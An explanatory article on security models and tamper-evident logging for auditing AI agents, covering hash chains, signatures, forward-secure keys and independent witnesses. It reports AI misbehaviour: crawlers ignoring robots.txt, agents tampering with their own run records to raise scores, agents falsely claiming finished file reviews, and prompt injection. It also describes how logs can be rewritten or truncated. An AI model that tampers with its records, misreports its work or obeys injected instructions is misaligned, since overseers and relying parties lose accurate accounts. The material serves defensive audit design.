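# Security controls that hold against hostile participants, and controls that need honest ones

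## What a control assumes about the people and programs it governs

A security control is a measure that limits what someone can do to a system or leaves evidence of what they did, such as a lock, a password check, a log or an audit. Every control rests on assumptions about its participants, meaning the people, organisations and programs whose conduct it governs or relies on. Some controls work only while participants behave honestly, while others can still stop or expose a participant who forges a record, leaves something out of it or denies what happened. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as fetching web pages or paying invoices. The difference matters to anyone who deploys them, because most of what people know about an agent's work comes from records that the agent's own side wrote.

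### A request and a refusal

Websites use both kinds of control. A site owner who wants to keep out crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages automatically, can publish robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each crawler should avoid. The owner can also give approved visitors a key, which is a long secret string, and set up the server to return an error instead of the page for any request without a valid key. Robots.txt works only on crawlers whose operators choose to follow it, while the key check works on all crawlers because the server does not send the page without a valid key.

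AI crawlers have been obeying robots.txt less often. TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers and sells AI firms access to their pages, counts requests for pages that the file puts off limits. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that these rose from 3.3% of AI bot requests in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, also using TollBit data, gives 30% for the last quarter of 2025, and 42% for ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages to help answer ChatGPT users' questions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports a newer TollBit figure, that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites in the first half of 2026, but this uses a different unit and can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

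These numbers need care because TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem and samples only its own network, which had 3,906 publishers in the latest count described in Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. More importantly, the counts cover only identified bots, mostly those that give their own name, so the published rates largely leave out disobedience by crawlers that hide their identity. TollBit itself warns that the newest AI browsers look like human visitors in a site's logs. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the network company Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler, which Perplexity disputed.

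A program can also disobey without deceit. OpenAI's documentation states that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same position, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). There is also some evidence that the file fails most often when owners rely on it most. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for AI buyers, cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which crawlers obeyed stricter directives less.

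Whether an AI agent obeys a site's ban on scraping can depend heavily on what the user tells it. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) gave six agents a page-fetching tool and told them to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping. Five of the six almost never held back; the sixth, Grok 4.2, did so on 11% of the sites. Only 602 of the sites state the ban in robots.txt, and the rest state it only in their terms of service, so the experiment tests scraping bans in general. The researchers then varied the prompt while the sites' rules stayed the same. When they told Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with each site's rules, it held back on 40.1% of the prohibited sites. When they pasted the text of the rules into the prompt, it held back on 83.6%, and adding a stern legal warning raised that only to 85.9%. When they told it to ignore the rules, it refused on 99.7%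 of the prohibited sites, but also on 98.5% of a separate set of sites that had no ban. Imperial and colleagues note that pasting in the rules is laborious for the user, and a site owner cannot make anyone do it.

Some site owners now block crawlers. From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks AI training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages that carry advertisements, for domains newly joining its network. PPC Land describes this as replacing a control that crawler operators can ignore with one they cannot. That slightly overstates the change, because Cloudflare can only block bots it recognises, and a crawler posing as a person may still get through. A key check avoids that weakness by ignoring what the visitor claims to be. Signed requests, which let a crawler prove who operates it, avoid it too. But a key check still admits a thief with a stolen key, and it doesn't control what an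 approved visitor does with the page afterwards.

### Models of conduct

Cryptographers and designers of distributed systems state their assumptions about participants as models of what a participant may do. A proof that a control is secure holds only if participants behave as the model allows.

An honest firm stores each entry as it arrives and does nothing else. A semi-honest firm, also known as honest but curious, stores every entry faithfully but reads them all to learn what it can about the company's suppliers and cash. Encryption protects well enough against a semi-honest firm because the firm always follows the protocol, the agreed sequence of steps. In *How to Play Any Mental Game*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1987) first designed joint computations for semi-honest participants that keep each party's input secret from the others. They then extended the design to participants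 who break the protocol, by making every party prove, without revealing its secrets, that each message it sent followed the protocol.

Some controls assume a covert participant, one that will cheat if it is unlikely to get caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced this model for businesses and institutions with a reputation to lose. It requires the honest parties to catch any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In one of the paper's protocols, one party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of a computation. The other picks all but one at random to open and inspect, and the two run the copy that remains. A single bad copy escapes inspection with probability 1/ℓ, so with ten copies the inspecting party catches the cheat about 90% of the time. Protecting against a participant that will cheat whatever the risk requires considerably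 more work.

A rational firm cheats when it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose it gains G from an undetected alteration and loses L if caught, and auditors catch an alteration with probability ε. The firm then cheats whenever (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. If ε is 0.9, a penalty just over one ninth of the gain deters it. If ε is 0.01, the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain, and any part of it beyond what would bankrupt the firm adds no deterrence.

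*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) models rational participants alongside altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even against their own interest, and Byzantine ones, which may do anything. Its example is a backup service in which strangers' computers store each other's files, and any owner can save disk space by quietly deleting other people's data. Older designs assumed that only a limited fraction of the machines would misbehave. That assumption fails if misbehaving benefits the owner, because every owner then has the same reason to do it.

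A malicious firm may alter, omit or replay entries, show different logs to different readers, or stop answering, even at a loss to itself. Cryptographers call such behavior "malicious". Distributed-systems researchers call it "Byzantine", after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), and also use the term for machines that are merely broken and behave unpredictably. In the paper's example, a commander and two lieutenants must agree on whether to attack, and one of the three may be a traitor. If a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant tells him the commander said "retreat", he cannot tell which of them is lying. The paper proves that, with unsigned messages, loyal generals can reach agreement despite m traitors only if there are at least 3m + 1 generals in all.

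Designing for malicious participants mostly covers the other kinds too if the control tolerates any number of malicious participants, though this adds overhead. It isn't enough when the control tolerates only up to a third of them. If everyone using the backup service is selfish, for example, they exceed that limit even though none of them is malicious.

### The parties to an agent's run

An AI agent is really several participants, although it looks like one. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, the table lists the parties to a run and what each could forge, alter, omit, replay or deny if it were hostile.

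| Party | Part in the run | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next action from the text it receives | Its stated reasons and its summary of the work |
| Harness | Runs the agent, calls tools for the model and usually writes the record | Any entry, and any tool result it passes to the model |
| Operator | The organisation that runs the agent and its harness | Whatever the harness writes, and the harness itself |
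| User | Sets the task and approves steps | What they asked for or approved |
| Outside service | Receives the agent's requests; here, the bank | Whether a request arrived and what it contained |
| Log keeper | Stores the record after the harness writes it | Old entries, their order, and which version a reader sees |
| Auditor | Examines the record later and reports on it | The findings |

Another role, the relying party, applies across the table. A relying party must make a decision based on a record but was not present when the record was made. Examples are a supplier disputing a payment, an insurer, and a court. Which parties might have lied determines how much a relying party can trust a record, and whether the surviving records can settle the claim at all.

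In practice the rows overlap, since the operator often keeps the log and sometimes pays the auditor. The term "agent" is also ambiguous. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish between the trained model, its configuration (the standing instructions, tools and credentials of one deployment), the process running at a given moment, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. Thousands of processes can share one configuration. According to survey figures in the same report, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. A bank that receives a request under a shared key can identify the key but learns very little about which agent sent the request.

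### How an agent's side turns hostile

"Hostile" describes what a participant may do, whatever the cause, so an agent need not be malicious to count as hostile. An agent's side can become hostile in at least three ways.

Language models read their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so a model may mistake a sentence hidden in an invoice or a web page ("also send the customer list to this address") for an order from the user. Planting such sentences is called prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues point out that injected prompts, stolen credentials and abused tools all work without any change to the underlying model. A check that the right model is running would therefore not detect these attacks.

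The operator may have a reason to falsify the record of what the agent did. If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the operator may owe the money, and the operator also owns the harness, the disk and the passwords to both. Even if the model behaved perfectly, the operator could alter the record before a supplier's lawyer asks for it.

An agent may also misreport its work because doing so raises its score. Developers train agents by rewarding measured success, and operators often give them a number to raise. If a false report raises that number more easily than finishing the work does, optimizing for the number favours the false report, even when no outsider is involved and nobody wants that result. In tests published in 2026 in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found that agents could alter the records of their own runs when a user asked, when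 a malicious add-on tricked them into it, and on their own when it improved their score.

The three routes require different models of conduct. An operator with a licence and customers is plausibly covert or rational, so a good chance of detection and a large fine will do much to deter misconduct. An agent following an attacker's instructions must be treated as malicious because the attacker bears none of the penalty, so ε and L have no deterrent effect. The score-seeking agent resembles a rational participant, but its gains and losses are measured in points, so a fine on the operator changes the agent's behaviour only if somebody builds the fine into the score.

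### Hash, signature, integrity, completeness

Controls that hold up against such participants mostly use two mathematical tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full fingerprint is always 256 bits long, whether the input is one word or a year of logs. Two inputs with the same fingerprint must exist, but finding a pair by brute force would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. A supplier who records the hash of a payment log on Monday can therefore tell on Friday whether anyone has edited Monday's entries. The supplier must keep that hash where the editor cannot reach it, because anyone can compute a hash, and an editor who controls both the log and the stored fingerprint can replace both.

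A digital signature is a mark on data that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the bank signs "received £40 for Acme" and someone changes the 40 to 400, the check fails. Signatures also help the lieutenants identify a traitorous commander. If each general signs his orders and the others pass them on intact, a commander who sends "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other is exposed when they compare the two signed orders. Lamport and his co-authors showed that with unforgeable signatures the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. But a valid signature does not guarantee that a statement is true, because the bank can sign a false receipt and a thief with the bank's private key can sign anything.

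Both tools protect integrity, which means that a record has not changed since someone wrote it. Completeness, which means that the record includes every event of the stated kind, is much harder to ensure. Suppose the agent makes payments of £40, £15 and £900, but the harness logs only the first two. The log's hash matches and its signature checks out, so it has integrity, but it is missing the £900 payment. If the harness logs all three and someone later changes 900 to 90, the log is complete but no longer has integrity. Numbering the entries reveals a gap where someone deleted a line, but not a payment that the harness never numbered. To find that payment, the supplier needs other evidence, such as the bank's list of debits.

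### What "trusted" means

In security engineering, calling something trusted is closer to a warning than to praise. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* gives a definition from the US National Security Agency, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. A component can easily be trusted without being trustworthy.

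Certificate authorities are the textbook example of a control that relies on a trusted party. These companies sign statements that a given public key belongs to a given website, and browsers accept the statements. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that the Dutch government's sites relied on, and issued themselves certificates for Google's addresses. Someone then used the certificates to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. The signatures were cryptographically valid, but the guarantee failed because it depended on DigiNotar signing only true statements.

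You can work out whom a control relies on, and for what, fairly mechanically by listing everyone whose lie or failure would make its guarantee false. For the web server with the key check, that means whoever runs the server, whoever issues keys and everyone who holds one. For a log that an agent's harness writes to a local disk, it means the harness, the operator, anyone with an administrator's password, and the agent as well if its permissions extend to that disk. If a copy of each entry goes to an outside log keeper as it is written, the guarantee no longer depends on the operator leaving sent entries unaltered, unless the operator and log keeper collude. It still depends on the operator for any entry the operator never sends.

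## Deciding who might lie and what would expose them

Listing the parties that a control trusts shows who could break it, but not whether anyone would notice if they did. One way to find out is to take a claim that someone wants to believe about the agent and identify which records would look different if it were false. Auditors of company accounts already work this way, and before they accept an engagement, they ask whether they have suitable criteria and can get the evidence. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapted the method to agents and proved some limits on what can be determined from records.

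### The procedure

Suppose the operator of the invoice-paying agent tells suppliers that a manager approves every large payment. A supplier who wants to rely on this claim can take four steps.

1. State the claim, with its policy, version and period. "Large" and "approves" need definite meanings. A checkable version might read: under version 2 of the payments policy, every payment above £500 that the agent made in March had a manager's approval, for that payee and that amount, before the money left.
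2. List the records that would settle it, and agree how to read them before anyone opens them. Here they are the harness's log of payments, the approval system's list of approvals and the bank's list of debits.
3. For each record, name who writes it, who can change it afterwards and who holds the keys that sign it. These are often different people. The approval system may write its own entries while one of the operator's administrators can edit its database.
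4. Suppose each party lies, and ask whether any record would differ. If the harness leaves out a £900 payment, the bank still lists the debit. If the harness invents an approval, the approval system has no matching entry. But if the administrator adds a backdated approval the next day, all three records agree and nothing exposes the lie.

The supplier now knows that the claim can hold if the harness is dishonest, but not if the administrator is. The operator could fix this by sending each approval to an outsider as the manager gives it. Otherwise, the supplier has to decide whether to trust the administrator.

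The operator is easy to leave out of the fourth step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, excludes failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed governance. That limit is reasonable, but anyone who borrows controls from the framework still has to ask what happens if the operator lies.

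Some claims, such as "our agent is safe", can't be checked because they specify no policy, period or record. Others need rewording. Zhao and colleagues go through six claims that operators commonly make, including "our logs are complete and tamper-proof". An auditor can check a log's signatures, compare it with a checkpoint (a signed statement of the log's length and current hash at a given time) that another party holds, and test it for gaps against a record that the agent does not write. These checks don't show that the log is tamper-proof, and they can't reveal events that no second record covers. "The deployed agent is the one we documented" is easier to check, because the records of each run can identify the model, the tool definitions and the controls in force.

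### Three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action of a given kind met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that at least one such action broke the policy. It is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one conforms. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. The group's earlier framework, *Auditable Agents* (2026), judged single actions, so it did not need evidence that the records were complete.

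The proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

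In the central lemma, the claim is true in world w₁ and false in world w₂, but both worlds leave the same records R. The rule reads only R, so it must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

For example, an agent sends emails a and b with permission and email c without it, then leaves c out of its log. The log lists only a and b, as it would if c had never been sent, so an auditor cannot tell from this log alone whether every email had permission. A gateway log that lists c would show that it was sent.

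Three corollaries follow.

The first is about coverage. If a violation could always have happened without changing the independent records that a rule reads, no sound rule can ever return "supported". When the claim is false, that answer is wrong. When the claim is true, the same records could have come from a world with one extra violation that the audited party left out of its own records. The claim is false in that world, so the lemma rules out "supported" in this case too. This applies to any rule that reads only the audited party's own records.

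The second is about authorization. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action together with the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient or the amount. If the independent records do not show such an approval for an action, no sound rule returns "supported", because the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it. An approval recorded only by the agent's side does not help, and neither does an independent approval record that omits the recipient.

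The third corollary is that integrity does not guarantee completeness. Signatures, hash chains (in which each entry contains the hash of the one before) and even checkpoints held by outsiders cannot make up for events missing from the record if they protect only what the audited party chose to submit. Every check still passes, as with the unlogged £900 payment. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its record in 28 runs, and its own hash chain verified every time.

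Refuting the claim that every external email the agent sent had permission takes much less evidence than confirming it. Suppose the gateway lists 400 external emails for March and the auditor matches 399 of them to permissions. If the agent sent the remaining email and the permissions log is complete, the claim is false. The log must be complete because otherwise the permission might have been given but not recorded. If the auditor instead matches all 400, but an email could have left by a route that avoids the gateway, the claim is still undecidable.

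The word "every" makes this test stricter than an ordinary audit. Financial auditors take samples and tolerate small errors, an approach Zhao and colleagues leave aside. An operator could instead claim that at least 99% of emails met the policy, and one bad email in 400 would not refute that. Unrecorded emails would still be a problem, because nobody would know the total number of emails.

The corollaries also give only necessary conditions. An independent record is not enough to support a claim if the agent can act without being recorded.

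### One claim about email, in five states

Zhao and colleagues work through a case they constructed for teaching. No agent ran, all the records are invented, and the case measures nothing, as they acknowledge. They also did not test the method on real or planted violations.

A firm's document agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm says "a person approves every external email". Its setup follows a draft internet standard that began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), and a standards working group has since adopted the draft under a new name. An authorization server issues grants, which are permissions for who may do what and within which limits.

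The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email is sent. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, because approving each email separately may teach the approver to click yes without reading.

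The rewritten claim is narrower than what the firm told the public. It leaves out emails without attachments, so an agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of a message would not violate it. A relying party should compare the two wordings before trusting a verdict.

Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, the authorization server records grants in another, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records deliveries in the third.

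In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The auditor can't determine whether the claim is true, because the configuration shows what the agent could do but doesn't include any emails it sent.

State B adds an email that met the policy. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user, Alvarez, approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it at 10:02:15 with a matching hash. The claim about March holds only if the records for every other delivery match in the same way.

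The violation occurs in State C, where the agent sent an attachment to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log shows that Alvarez clicked a confirmation in its chat window, and the gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant covering the email, which contradicts the March claim. Kasselman and colleagues likewise hold that a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not by itself amount to authorization, and that the system must tie it to a grant. The verdict does not establish whether Alvarez intended to send the email or who is legally responsible for it.

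In State D, the agent's log lists no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log may have recorded a grant, so the auditor cannot report a violation. The email is undecidable, and losing the log is a separate failing. A similar gap before 6 March could have invalidated the finding in State C, because the missing grant might have been recorded there.

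State E has a signed, hash-chained agent log that passes every check. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, someone may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no grant for the fourth email either, but the gateway does not record which program sent it. Nobody can tell whether the policy applied, so State E is also undecidable.

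State C alone settles the March claim. Without it, the claim would stay undecidable until the auditor had matched every delivery to a grant. Each undecidable result also shows the firm a gap it can fix, such as a gateway that doesn't record the sending program.

### When the premises fail

The model assumes that independent writers are accurate, that the audited party may leave things out but never makes things up, and that nobody colludes. If any of these assumptions is dropped, more worlds are possible. A rule that must be right in more worlds can decide less, so the three corollaries still hold. The definite findings are at risk, namely that a particular email met the policy or that one exception refutes the claim.

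**An independent writer can be honest and still wrong.** *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that observed 3,413 public addresses and hashed what they returned. It had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the response. Of these, 74 had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read. The hash of a truncated response is correct for the bytes that were read, and anyone can sign it, but it does not cover the rest of the response.

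If the firm's mail gateway had such a limit, its hash of a large attachment would not match the one in the grant, and a properly approved email would look like a violation. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose noting in every important record whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

The model also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. A thief with Alvarez's password could approve a grant, and all three logs would match.

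**Agents do invent actions.** The natural lie about the email claim is to leave out a violation, but for a claim such as "the agent read every file", it is to report work that never happened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks whose files all fit within each model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agents did not open every file, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as opening it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 of the classified user complaints, or 10.3%, described an agent claiming an action it had not performed. Complaints cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that it happens outside laboratories.

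In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the agents made false statements in their final replies, which the recorded tool calls exposed. So the premise fails for anything the model writes about itself, but it may still hold for an honest harness's list of tool calls. A dishonest harness can invent tool calls, and people can falsify records too. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues doing this. Brandes also built four automatic checks for records of decisions, and points out that a false record can pass all of them because its truth depends on something outside the record.

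The claim in State C also becomes undecidable again if the agent's log entry might be invented. The gateway shows that an email left the account, but people may use that account too, so only the agent's own log links the email to the agent. The claim would stay undecidable until the gateway could identify the sending program. An operator seldom gains by inventing its own violation, but an attacker who controlled the agent might do so to blame Alvarez.

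**Colluding writers count as one.** Teams at the same firm keep all three logs in the email case. This protects well against a misbehaving agent or one careless team, but poorly against a director who can tell the identity team to add a grant and the IT team to delete a delivery record. Once they comply, the audited party includes all three writers. No independent log remains, so no sound rule can support the claim. The evidence that contradicted it is also gone from the logs, though the recipient at example.net would still have the email.

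The practical remedy is to treat everyone who answers to the same boss as one party and repeat the fourth step of the procedure. Some assumption about collusion always remains, because if every writer agrees on the same false history, the lemma implies that no evidence is left to decide whether it is true. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the parties do not collude outside the relationships their method examines. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest.

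### Whose dishonesty each control survives

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary whose tampering would still show. An agent's own account of its work doesn't reliably reveal tampering by anyone. Logs that the operator or model provider controls reveal edits by the agent. Signed records with checkpoints witnessed by outsiders also reveal later rewriting by the operator and the provider. Records made under remote attestation, in which hardware signs a measurement of the software it is running, get the top grade because they also reveal fabrication from the start. No grade covers an adversary who breaks the attestation hardware itself. The scale covers only tampering, so a record with the top grade can still omit the action that matters.

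How much a signed log can expose depends on when an intruder takes over the machine. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, protects the entries written before the takeover but cannot guarantee that later ones are true. A gateway log can expose omissions only on the channels it watches. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording systems of several agents, numbers the entries on each of those channels, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap.

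Designers use the word "receipt" for two different things. In *CATP* (2026), the machine that authorizes an agent's action signs the receipt, so the receipt cannot prove that the machine was honest. In Figuera's design, the service that receives the agent's request signs it, so a hostile operator cannot forge one without the service's key. An operator can still avoid receipts by acting without calling any service that issues them, and a log that returns only ten of twenty receipts still passes every check on those ten. In the table, "receipt" always means one issued by the receiving service.

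| Control | Survives lies by | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Self-kept log | The model, if it cannot write to the log | The harness or operator lies |
| Confirmation box in the agent's interface | The model, if the harness shows the exact action and records the click itself | The harness or operator lies, or someone else uses the account |
| Signed log, operator holds the key | A log keeper without the key | The operator rewrites and re-signs it, or the harness writes false entries |
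| Signed log with checkpoints held outside | The operator, for entries already under a checkpoint | The harness omits or invents an entry before the checkpoint |
| Gateway log kept by another team | The model, the harness and the team that runs the agent | The gateway's keeper lies, both teams obey the same dishonest boss, or the action takes another route |
| Receipt from the receiving service | The model, the harness and the operator | The service lies or colludes, someone withholds the receipt, or the action calls no such service |
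| Remote attestation | An operator that swaps the software or fabricates its records elsewhere | An attacker breaks the hardware's protection, or the approved software itself misbehaves or follows a planted instruction |

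## Keeping a log that its keeper cannot rewrite or show in two versions

A log's keeper can falsify it after writing it by changing an old entry, deleting the newest ones, or showing different versions to different readers. A signature prevents none of this if the keeper holds the signing key. Most defences send a small piece of data, often only 32 bytes, to someone the keeper does not control. They protect what the log contained when the data was sent, so they do not detect entries that were already false when the keeper wrote them.

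### Chaining the entries

Suppose the invoice-paying agent makes five payments, which the keeper logs in a hash chain as entries e₁ to e₅. Starting from a fixed value h₀, such as a row of zeros, the keeper computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The table shows what happens if someone changes the third payment from £900 to £90.

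| Entry | Payment | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | h₁ | h₁ |
| 2 | £15 | h₂ | h₂ |
| 3 | £900, changed to £90 | h₃ | h₃′ |
| 4 | £60 | h₄ | h₄′ |
| 5 | £25 | h₅ | h₅′ |

If an editor changes the amount in entry 3 but leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the entry does not match h₃. The editor can avoid this by also replacing the last three hashes, which takes a computer a fraction of a millisecond and produces a valid chain. The new chain ends in h₅′ instead of h₅, but only someone who kept a copy of the original h₃, h₄ or h₅ can detect the change. A supplier who wrote down h₂ after the second payment can't, because h₂ is the same in both versions.

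Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package that writes a chained log of an agent's actions, and notes that an operator can still delete a day's records, rebuild the chain and hand over a file that passes the package's own test. The proposed fix is to have an outside witness periodically store the number of records and the latest hash. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, hopes to sell that service, but the argument for an outside witness doesn't depend on who provides it.

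Published detection rates can hide whether a log would catch a careful editor or only a careless one. In simulated tests of *Agent Flight Recorder*, a hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in a 10,000-event log. It missed the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. But the simulated attacker evidently did not recompute the later hashes, which would have avoided detection at all ten positions.

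### Keys that the machine erases

Anyone can recompute a hash chain because it contains no secret. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. Adding one to each entry stops people without the key from rewriting the log without being detected, but an intruder who takes over the logging machine finds the key there and can re-tag the whole log.

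Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this in a 1997 technical report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. A year later Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, built a full protocol on a similar idea. The logging machine and a trusted server first agree on a key k₁. The machine tags entry 1 with k₁, computes the next key from it, and erases k₁. It does the same after every entry:

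kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

Nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds k₆ but can't work out k₅ or any earlier key, and so can't make a valid tag for a changed entry 3. The server still has k₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. But if the intruder arrives before the machine has replaced k₅, they can forge a tag for entry 5 too.

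In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, the tag on entry i covers the chain value hᵢ, which depends on all the entries up to i. Schneier and Kelsey concluded that checking the last tag amounts to checking the whole log. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), showed that this check can miss a change. Suppose an intruder breaks in after entry 4 and finds k₅. The intruder changes entry 2, recomputes h₂ to h₄, and adds an entry 5 with a correct tag. The tags on entries 2 to 4 are now wrong. But a reader who checks the log before the trusted server has a copy sends the server only the last hash and its tag, and those match. The server detects the change only when it receives the full log and checks each tag.

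Keys that change in this way, called forward-secure keys, work only if the machine was honest until the break-in. They protect an operator's log against an intruder, or against an agent that an injected prompt has taken over partway through a run, but they don't protect a supplier against the operator, who can copy k₁ before the first entry and forge the entire log. Nobody outside can confirm that a machine erased a key. The server that checks the tags could also forge them, because it holds the same keys. Later versions avoid that last problem by using digital signatures instead of MACs.

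### Cutting off the end

An intruder usually wants to remove the newest entries because they record the break-in. The intruder can delete entries 4 and 5 of a five-entry log without a key, and the remaining three still form a valid chain with genuine tags. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and showed that it works against Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, Bellare and Yee's scheme, and a later scheme that uses signatures.

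Schneier and Kelsey partly solved this problem by having the machine write a closing entry and erase the last key when it finishes a log. An intruder who then cuts the log back to entry 3 would need k₄ to write a new closing entry in fourth place, and k₄ is gone. The machine also registers each new log with the server at the start, so deleting the whole file is noticeable. But an agent that runs for weeks keeps its log open for weeks, and if the log stops without a closing entry, the server can't distinguish truncation from a crash.

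The machine could instead write an entry at fixed intervals, so that a missing minute would show. Ma and Tsudik object that events come in bursts and a fixed schedule wastes the machine's capacity. They recommend folding all the tags into one. In the simplest version, the machine keeps a running value

σᵢ = H(σᵢ₋₁ ‖ tagᵢ)

and erases both the old running value and the separate tag. After five entries only σ₅ exists. An intruder who cuts the log back to entry 3 must produce σ₃, and has neither σ₃ nor the tags to rebuild it. This costs less storage than keeping a hash and a tag for every entry, which takes at least 64 bytes per entry at current key lengths. The price is that nobody can check one entry without the rest. Keeping the separate tags for convenience would let an intruder rebuild σ₃, so Ma and Tsudik needed a stronger version of the scheme for that case.

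A hostile operator can defeat the folded tag by saving σ₃ when it is created and later cutting the log back to three entries. The outside witness can still detect this from its two numbers. If the witness recorded "5 entries, h₅" last night, a three-entry log this morning is too short, whoever shortened it. A dishonest keeper can still remove entries written since the last checkpoint, so the interval between checkpoints determines how much can be lost.

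### Write-once storage and published hashes

Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s and attached a printer so that the intruder couldn't delete the evidence. Cloud storage services now sell a software equivalent that blocks the deletion of a file before a set date.

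Write-once storage preserves the entries themselves, whereas a witness to a hash chain who holds only h₅ can prove that a log is false but can't recover the true one. However, an operator who owns the discs can burn a second one with a different history and throw the first away. Careful designers therefore use both, with write-once copies to keep the content and a hash held elsewhere to show whether anyone has swapped them.

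*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, describes a way to prove when a document existed without trusting the timestamping service. A customer sends the service the document's hash and gets back a signed, numbered certificate with the date and a hash linking it to the previous certificate. To backdate a document to number 42, a dishonest service would have to fit it between certificates 41 and 43, which strangers already hold. The service could still invent a long false chain if it controlled enough of the customers. Surety, a company that grew out of this work, addressed this by printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week from 1995, so that anyone rewriting the chain would also have to change every copy of the newspaper.

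Such a hash shows that the entries existed by the day it was published, but not that they were new, because a keeper can write an entry and publish its hash years later. To show that an entry isn't older than it claims, the keeper can include in it something nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's share prices.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest a similar role for logging machines, with each periodically writing the other's latest hash into its own log. An attacker who rewrites one log must then also rewrite every log that refers to it.

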